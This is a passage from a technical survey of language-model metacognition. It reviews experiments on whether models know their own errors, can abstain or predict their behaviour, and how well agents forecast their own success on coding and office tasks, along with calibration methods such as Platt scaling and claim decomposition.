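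On ConfidenceBench, the model reports its confidence as a number for every question and can choose an answer however unsure it is. On AbstentionBench, it reports no number and has to abstain without being invited to. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. A model gets no credit there for abstaining because an answerable question is too hard for it, though on ConfidenceBench it would do well to report 25% confidence.

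In Nelson and Narens' terms, one benchmark mainly tests monitoring and the other tests both monitoring and control. Several results suggest that reasoning models fail partly at control. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. A prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

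It is therefore possible that reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate while reasoning training makes models less willing to abstain. Testing this would require giving a model the same unanswerable questions before and after reasoning training, and recording both its confidence and whether it abstains. Until someone runs that test, designers have good reason to ask the model for its confidence and let a separate program decide whether to send the answer.

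## Experiments on whether models have access to their own knowledge

Steyvers and Peters point out that, in people, privileged access to one's own thoughts separates metacognition from judging somebody else's mind. The benchmarks in the previous section can't show whether a language model has such access or only a general sense of which questions are hard, because a signal with no information about a particular model can still score very well on them.

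Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both get 500 right, A alone gets another 200 right, B alone gets a different 200 right, and both get the last 100 wrong, so each model gets 700 right. Suppose both models also have the same confidence signal that is high on the first 500 questions, medium on the 400 that only one model got right, and low on the last 100. The signal's AUROC is about 0.90 for each model.

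A router (a program that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right) gains nothing from this signal. It has to pick at random on the 400 questions where the choice matters, so it gets about 700 right in total, the same as A alone. If each model's confidence perfectly reflected its own knowledge, the router would get 900 right. The shared signal also misses errors specific to one model. If most models get the tenant's ten-day limit right but her assistant gets it wrong, the question looks easy and the assistant's confidence stays high.

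### The case that confidence is shared

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, conclude that models know what language models in general can do but know little about their own particular abilities. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, contracts, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer correctly without extra material, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution.

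Moran and Whiting first examined how far the models' answers could come from a common source. Suppose every model gives each question a hidden ease score and answers yes when the score passes the model's own threshold. A model with a low threshold might answer yes to the easiest 900 of 1,000 questions, and one with a high threshold only to the easiest 100. The two rank the questions identically, yet the ordinary correlation between their answers is just 0.11. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the hidden scores agree. It is high when disagreements run one way, with the low-threshold model answering yes and the high-threshold model answering no.

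Factor analysis then estimates how much of the variation in the hidden scores a single common score could explain. This was 55% for general knowledge and 48% for academic subjects. For 20 unrelated models it would be about 5%, or somewhat more by chance. On the contracts, the largest factor explained 36% and the next 31%, so a single common score describes the results poorly. Moran and Whiting argue that models that almost always answer yes, or almost always no, make the number of factors look larger than it is. They treat the results for mathematics and programming as exploratory, because the data violated the method's assumptions.

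A common score is not in itself evidence against self-knowledge, because 20 models with perfect self-knowledge would also largely agree if the same questions were hard for all of them. On the general-knowledge questions, one factor did explain about 68% of the variation in which answers were right. Moran and Whiting compared this performance factor with the confidence factor and found a correlation of 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 when they excluded questions on which nearly all the models had the same result or the same confidence. Part of that drop is expected, since removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation.

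Their pairwise test checks more directly whether model A does better than model B when A says it can answer and B says it can't. The score, Kendall's τ, is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in results, and approaches 1 as the more confident model more reliably does better. It averaged 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on the easier competition mathematics.

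To find out how high the score could have been, they shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping every yes or no together with the result it referred to. This leaves the fit between each model's confidence and its own results unchanged, but removes any agreement between models about which questions are hard. The shuffled scores were clearly higher than the real ones, except in competition mathematics. In the real data, A's confidence must therefore predict B's results almost as well as it predicts A's, which cancels most of the difference the test is meant to measure.

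The small scores that remained could come from differences in overall ability. Suppose B refuses every question and correctly says it can't answer any. Comparing A with B then just reproduces A's own confidence and results, so A gets a good pairwise score even if it only knows which questions are easy for everyone. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the average score fell to about zero on every benchmark except competition mathematics. (This leaves fewer pairs, so a very small effect would be harder to detect.)

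### The mathematics exception

In competition mathematics, confidence still predicted which of two equally accurate models would do better on a problem. The effect came almost entirely from pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary model, whose median score was 0.129. Pairs of models of the same type showed no significant effect.

When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it. Moran and Whiting detected this with a simple program that counted a response as an attempted solution if it had at least three of five features, including mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases such as "which gives". They exclude such cases because they define metacognition as assessing an ability without using it.

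Reliability doesn't require such a narrow definition. A tenant would be happy for her assistant to work through the problem before saying whether it can help. A router benefits less from confidence reported after an attempt, because the compute has already been used. It is more worrying that the difference in confidence between two reasoning models didn't predict which one would be right, since if both attempt the problem, each could in principle detect whether its own attempt succeeded. An attempt may show that a model is stuck without showing that its finished solution is wrong.

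### What yes-or-no answers leave out

Moran and Whiting asked for a single yes or no because models use numerical scales differently, which would complicate comparisons. But a yes-or-no answer discards a lot of information. System B from the first section stated either 95% or 60% confidence, so it would presumably have said yes to all 1,000 questions, and its AUROC would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.5. In the pairwise test, two models at 95% and 60% would count as equally confident.

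They partly addressed this by asking one or two models per benchmark the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and using the share of yes answers as a graded confidence. The table compares the AUROC of this confidence with that of two alternatives. One is the average of all the models' single yes-or-no answers. The other is a simple classifier that uses counts of features in the question and in the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the words "maybe" and "wait".

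| Questions | Model | Its own graded confidence | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Contracts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
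| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The 20-model average predicted a model's errors at least about as well as the model's own confidence did. But averaging across models removes noise that one model's answers contain, so a fairer comparison would use 20 answers from one other model. The classifier's best results show that a model's reasoning can contain signs of error that its yes-or-no answer doesn't reflect. However, the classifier had the advantage of learning from graded answers, which the model didn't have. When Moran and Whiting applied classifiers trained on factual tasks to mathematical ones, and vice versa, most did little better than chance.

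The study therefore gives good reason not to choose between models based on their yes-or-no forecasts. It doesn't show that percentage forecasts would fail too, because nobody ran the pairwise test on them.

### Introspection about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied a case in which researchers can measure a model's internal preference directly. If the model gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here", it prefers the first. Researchers can then ask the model which sentence is better English and check whether its answer matches that preference.

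A match between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities isn't enough to prove introspection, because both could follow ordinary English usage. Song and colleagues therefore compared each of 21 open models with the others, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should predict its own probabilities better than they predict a twin's.

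The models showed no special access to their own knowledge. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's stated preferences predicted another model's probabilities better when the two were more similar, but being the same model gave no further advantage. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result. Weak ability can't fully explain this, since the models usually favored the grammatical sentence in both their stated preferences and their probabilities.

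The twins make this an unusually careful control, but they also make self-access hard to detect, because a twin's probabilities can be nearly identical to the model's own. The experiment also tests whether models can report fine differences in probability, and a model might be unable to do this even if it could tell whether it knows a fact. Song and colleagues note that larger closed models might give a positive result.

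### Models that predict their own behaviour

The strongest behavioural evidence for privileged access comes from an experiment that compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet given, such as what the second character would be or whether the reply would favour making money. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the right answers to such questions about itself, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama.

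On kinds of prompts absent from this training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. Accuracy at predicting the other model's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples.

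Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any information about the change. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying only on what it had learned about its past replies would have kept predicting the old ones.

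Song and colleagues object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may find its own behaviour easier to learn. A model more similar to Llama would have been a better comparison. The changed-behaviour test partly answers this objection, because it involves only one model. In any case, the models' ability to predict their own behaviour is narrow. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as always naming the most common answer. After fine-tuning, they still failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the tone of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

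Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates the start of its reply, then works out the property it was asked about. If so, it has access to what it would say, but not necessarily to whether that reply would be true.

Such access could still be useful when a model's answers vary. On one set of prompts, fine-tuned Llama's predictions also reflected how often it would give each possible answer, with an average error of 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for the outside model. A model that can predict how much its answers will vary could provide a measure like semantic entropy without generating ten answers. Like semantic entropy, this measure would miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

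A test more relevant to reliability is to have one model predict whether another will answer correctly. Binder and colleagues cite an early study by Kadavath and others that did this with models of about GPT-3's ability and found mixed but generally positive evidence of a self-advantage. Moran and Whiting found the opposite, but Kadavath's models were much weaker and were trained for the task.

### Games that avoid self-reports

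A model can produce convincing statements about its own uncertainty by imitating human writing. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed a method from animal research, in which an animal reveals uncertainty by declining a difficult trial. In his Delegate Game, a model sees examples of a teammate's performance, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, with the aim of maximising the team's score.

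Ackerman measured whether models chose not to answer the questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. He controlled for visible clues, such as topic, length and, for some models, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still showed a correlation between not answering and earlier errors, but the highest across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. When he used the model's uncertainty over the options in the earlier test instead of whether its answer was right, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

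This weak signal rarely improved results. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above that of the better player, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Models often relied on misleading clues instead. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those.

The other game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. In the control condition, he said the answer had been lost. A model that can predict its original answer will avoid it in the first case and repeat it in the second. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, he ruled out random choice, deliberately implausible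 choices and added noise as explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

The Delegate Game's controls don't rule out the shared signal that Moran and Whiting describe. They correct for how hard a question is for people, but not for how hard it is for other language models. A model with a good sense of what language models generally get wrong would pass the game without knowing anything specific to itself. Adding a second model's uncertainty to the analysis would test this.

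### Evidence from inside the model

Experiments that change a model's activations can go further, because the researcher knows what a correct report would be. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that this might happen, and he asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

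At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported one when there was none. Weak injections usually went undetected, and very strong ones made the output incoherent. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. Lindsey also checked that injections didn't just make the model answer yes to every question. The model may still have detected only that something was abnormal, and the injected pattern may then have led it to produce the word. Either way, detecting an injected concept is very different from detecting a missing fact. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, Opus 4.1 did poorly and gave contradictory explanations for its decisions.

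Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found a mechanism that can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions when it lacks the facts. A group of internal features that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names switch it off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model made up an answer about Batkin's sport.

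This explains one kind of confident error, in which the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised him and named a famous paper that he didn't write. The tenant's assistant could fail in the same way, because it is familiar with eviction appeals but may not know her county's deadline.

The intervention is good evidence that these features cause the model to answer or decline, at least on the prompts studied. It is weaker evidence of privileged access because, although familiarity depends on the model's own training, an outsider could often predict it from how famous a name is. Familiarity also indicates whether the model has seen the subject before, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows the answer.

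### How much self-access flagging needs

Sending doubtful answers to a person requires less self-knowledge than choosing between models. In the example with A and B, suppose a firm uses only A. If it uses the shared signal to escalate every question with medium or low confidence, it catches all 300 of A's errors but also refers 200 correct answers needlessly. Perfect self-knowledge would avoid those 200 referrals. If the firm can escalate only the 100 questions with low confidence, 200 errors remain among the other 900 answers, a rate of 22%.

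Real signals are much noisier, and they miss errors on questions that look easy. Other information can catch some of these errors. If A has often been wrong about local court deadlines, a record of its past mistakes will show the pattern, even if the model has no access to it. Comparing A's answers with B's will expose a new mistake that B doesn't share. In the example, the models disagree on all 400 questions that only one of them gets right, so a person who checks those disagreements finds all 200 errors that A makes and B doesn't. The comparison helps little when both models make the same mistake.

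Privileged access would be most useful when a model makes a new mistake on an easy-looking question and there is no second model to consult. Current evidence for such access is too weak to rely on in that situation. A buyer can test what a model's confidence adds by having a different model predict the first one's errors on the same cases. If the second model's predictions are just as good, the first model's confidence is probably measuring how hard the questions look.

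## Experiments on agents and robots that forecast their own success

Suppose the tenant's assistant is now an agent that files the appeal itself. It has to find the deadline, choose the right form, fill it in, pay the fee and submit everything through the court's website. The tenant wants to know beforehand how likely the agent is to succeed, because a failed attempt could make her miss the deadline.

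### How a task forecast differs from confidence in an answer

Small risks add up over the steps of a task, as they do over the claims in a long reply. Twenty independent steps that each have a 98% chance of succeeding will all succeed only about 67% of the time. But an agent that checks its work may notice a mistake and repair it, so multiplying the steps' probabilities can give a forecast that is too low.

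An agent's confidence in its latest step is a poor predictor of whether the whole attempt will succeed. If the agent picks the wrong form at step 2, it can carry out every later step correctly and be justifiably confident in each one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore separates predicting whether the whole attempt will reach its goal from judging whether the current step is correct. The attempt can also fail for reasons outside the model. For example, the court's website may be down, or a search may return last year's rules.

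A forecast made before a task starts can prevent a hopeless attempt. During the task, a forecast can trigger an early stop or a call to a person, and afterwards it can help someone decide whether to accept the result. In the experiments below, later forecasts were often no more accurate than earlier ones, even though they drew on more information.

### Betting on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on language models' forecasts of their own success. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The model estimated its chance of solving each task without attempting it, and separately attempted the task. The prompt warned that failing a task the model had expected to solve would be a very serious mistake.

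Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the ability to predict which tasks they would solve seemed to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before making its forecast. The results may therefore understate how well such a model can predict its success when it can reason first.

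In the second experiment, the model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one coding task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model saw the result before the next offer, so it could learn from experience.

To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and adjusted the set for two models released later. Each of the nine contracts is either solvable or unsolvable, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, and the experiment used each sequence once. Accepting or declining every contract therefore earns nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. Since the same tasks are solvable for every model, judging general difficulty is enough to do well, so the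 experiment can't show whether a model has privileged access to its own abilities.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline contracts, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, but every model's average forecast of its own success stayed above 50%, even though it could not complete half of the contracts it had seen.

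The gains came mostly from declining more contracts, since discrimination improved only slightly. Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of success on 60 contracts and 70% on another 40. It can solve 36 of the first group and 14 of the second. If it accepts all 100, it wins 50 and loses 50. If it accepts only the 60 it rated at 90%, it wins 36 and loses 24, for a profit of $12. The AUROC is 0.62 in both cases because the forecasts are the same, and the model has only learned that the contracts it rates at 70% lose money on average.

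### Sensible choices from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. At each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a cut-off in the forecast chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions. They were above 50%, the break-even point for someone who cares only about average profit, so the models were somewhat risk-averse.

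Suppose a model rates a contract at 80% when the true chance is 50%. It expects to earn

$$0.8\times \$1 - 0.2\times \$1 = \$0.60$$

so accepting is reasonable. In fact the contract is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0 on average. If failure cost $3, the model would still expect a profit of 20 cents, but it would lose an average of $1. Its reasoning from the estimate is sound in both cases. The loss comes from the 80%.

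This suggests that an engineer should work on the estimate first, since the decision will tend to follow. The evidence has two weaknesses. The model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen a decision to match the forecast. And if a model accepts almost everything, a low cut-off will fit its decisions whether or not the forecast influenced them. Barkan and colleagues also derived a utility function for each model, which measures how much the model values each additional dollar, and found that it always rose with profit. This adds little, because their formula gives a rising function for any cut-off between 0 and 100%.

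### Forecasts during a long task

The third experiment tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. A technical fault excluded one problem. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. After each call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

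All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. For only four of the ten, the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call. In the Sonnet models, this discrimination improved early and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they failed. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when they reviewed their finished work. The reasoning models did no better than the others, although Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage both calibration and changes of course.

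*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with newer models and harder tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines in about four files. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success from the untouched code, part of the first agent's work or the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

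Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the task, GPT's average forecast of success fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate of 27%. But the forecasts fell by similar amounts on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Claude's fell further on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38. A rule to abandon any attempt rated below 25% would have stopped many that were going to succeed. Gemini's forecasts did get somewhat better at separating successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

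The two studies may disagree about the direction of the change because they used different forecasters. In Barkan's experiment the agent rated its own progress, whereas in Kaddour's a second agent looked for signs of confusion in another agent's unfinished work. The models and tasks also differed. In both studies, seeing the work in progress did little to improve most forecasts. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a related finding that uncertainty is predictive only when a task is nearly complete.

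### Reviewing the finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also compared two ways of reviewing the finished patch. The ordinary reviewer estimated whether the patch was correct, and the adversarial reviewer had to look for bugs, such as unhandled cases, before making the same estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
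| Mean forecast, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast, bug-hunting review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-hunting review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Forecasts made before the task had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the early forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix required a technical name it could not look up. The ordinary reviewer gave 82% after seeing a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

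With only 100 tasks, however, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 for the ordinary review. Claude's intervals are just as wide, and Gemini's results include only 22 successes. The overconfidence is much more certain, since sampling error can't explain a gap of 34 points or more.

Looking for bugs can reveal a real fault. Another failed patch added a field to a list of data that a library website should fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a different part of the program would drop the field before it reached the user, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

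For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, bug-hunting lowered forecasts by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that didn't, so the average gain didn't come from finding faults. Subtracting 12 points from every ordinary forecast would have had nearly the same effect. This narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy but leaves the ranking of good and bad patches unchanged, so the AUROC didn't improve.

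Recalibration does this more cheaply. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses a record of successes and failures to fit a two-parameter curve that adjusts forecasts. It gave GPT's ordinary forecasts an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting, which cost more than twice as much ($0.52 per patch instead of $0.23). The error would probably be higher than 0.01 on new tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 35% would miss the success rate in a fresh sample of 100 by about 4 points on average. And since the original forecasts barely separate good patches from bad ones, the calibrated forecasts must be close to 35% for nearly every patch. They would help a manager predict how many of 100 patches will work, but not decide which ones to check.

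Bug-hunting lowered Gemini's forecasts by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These differences would suggest that bug-hunting helps the models tell failures from successes, but neither was statistically significant. None of the reviewers could run the code, so a reviewer with a working test suite might do much better.

In a small comparison of 25 patches, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's higher, so bias towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. The forecasts were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before the task, all three forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

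### Self-models built beside the system

Robotics engineers often put the self-model in a separate component, so that the robot's self-assessment doesn't depend on the same machinery that makes the mistakes. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning to develop systems that can forecast for a human partner how well they will do a task under given conditions. Research on "machine self-confidence" for autonomous vehicles has a similar aim. One method simulates a planned trip many times. If the vehicle arrives safely in 920 of 1,000 simulations, it forecasts a 92% chance of safe arrival. The simulator may leave out hazards such as ice, so the vehicle also needs an estimate of how well the simulator matches the real road.

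Robots can also learn to predict when their perception will fail. Suppose a robot detects obstacles with ordinary cameras, and engineers add a more accurate depth sensor during training. Whenever the cameras miss an obstacle that the sensor detects, the system labels that part of the image as a failure. A second network learns what these failures have in common, perhaps glare or a blank wall. The engineers can then remove the expensive sensor and use the network to predict where the cameras are likely to fail. An hour of driving produces thousands of labels, whereas a language agent may work for 15 minutes and produce one label, success or failure.

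Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, designed a self-model for language agents that can learn from a few hundred attempts. It works as follows:

1. Record the probability of every token the agent writes, from the first step to the last.
2. Summarise the record in 48 numbers. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the attempt.
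3. Fit a logistic formula, like the one for a simple probe, to past successes and failures. One version keeps only the most useful of the 48 numbers.
4. Apply the formula to a new attempt to get a probability of success.

The table compares this version with the agent's stated confidence on three question sets that the agent answered using tools: SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

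| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, self-model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, self-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The self-model improved both calibration and discrimination on the first two sets, but on Humanity's Last Exam nearly all the improvement was in calibration. The agent had been far too confident about questions it couldn't answer, and the self-model learned to give much lower confidence estimates.

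That lesson doesn't carry over automatically. A self-model trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a difference in reasoning patterns between the two. But its AUROC there was 0.645, almost the same as that of a self-model trained on the exam, so it ranked the attempts about equally well and only its overall level of confidence was wrong. A small sample of graded attempts should be enough to correct that. The transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA went worse because AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629, and recalibration can't repair the ranking.

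Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, where agents have to plan and use several tools. It was better calibrated than a self-model trained on GAIA (ECE of 0.118 against 0.142) but worse at separating successes from failures (AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686). They suggest it could become a universal reliability layer for agents, but its AUROC is much too low for that, and the method needs token probabilities, which several large providers no longer supply.

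### Search results and error messages

An agent's tools can distort its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues gave a small Qwen model either web search for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. For questions that the model got wrong with and without the tool, they measured its average confidence in the wrong answers.

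| | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model's confidence rises just because it has searched. The tenant's agent might find a page about appeals in another county and become more confident in the wrong deadline.

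The explanation is plausible, but search was tested only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the difference in subject could explain some of the contrast. The model had just 3 billion parameters. Even after training with code, its confidence in its wrong answers was nearly 90%.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. An earlier reward of this kind gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of the confidence, so right and wrong answers both scored 0 when the stated confidence was 0%. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with it became well calibrated, but its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%. The new reward gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. On a separate set of factual questions, it cut ECE from 0.610 to 0.192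 and raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.763, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.8% to 36.6%. The gains were smaller in hard mathematics, where ECE on the 2025 AIME competition fell only from 0.687 to 0.519.

### Breaking success into claims

A buyer who can't retrain a model or see its token probabilities can still read the record of what the agent did. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) start with the claim that the agent succeeded and have a language model split it into smaller claims that must all be true. For a bug fix, these might be that the program now gives the right result and that nothing else has broken. The model attaches evidence from the record to each claim and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. The model then rates each claim in a separate call, and the method multiplies the ratings.

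In one example, an agent enrolled an employee in a health insurance plan. Claims about individual steps, such as opening a case and notifying the employee, received ratings between 93% and 96%. Their combined rating was 71%, and including further claims about data integrity and company policy lowered it to 58%.

King and colleagues tested the method on about 2,100 attempts by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, and compared it with asking a model whether the attempt had succeeded. EnterpriseOps-Gym contains office workflows, and SkillsBench contains long tasks with supplied instructions. The ECE here uses groups of equal size.

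| Benchmark and success rate | Model giving the forecast | ECE, asked directly | ECE, claims | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 73% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, 39% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| SkillsBench, 49% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
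| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Multiplying numbers below 1 always lowers the result, so some of this improvement could be another downward shift. King and colleagues also recalibrated Qwen's forecasts with temperature scaling, a one-parameter relative of Platt scaling. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, this reduced the ECE of the direct forecast from 0.49 to 0.16 and that of the claims method from 0.13 to 0.07. Simple recalibration therefore achieves most of the improvement for Qwen, but unlike the claims method, it requires graded attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the claims method also improved discrimination on all three benchmarks, which no rescaling could have done.

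Multiplying the probabilities treats the claims as independent. If two claims tend to be true or false together, the same risk is counted twice and the forecast is too low. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts on EnterpriseOps-Gym averaged only 15% with the claims method, although 39% of the attempts succeeded. Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. In one successful attempt, the agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it. The method recorded the mistake but not the correction, rated the claim about company policy at 10%, and put the chance of success at 8%. A person who opened the record could see which claim was responsible and overrule it. With Qwen, the method costs 4 to 7 cents per attempt, while the attempts cost between 15 cents and about a dollar each.

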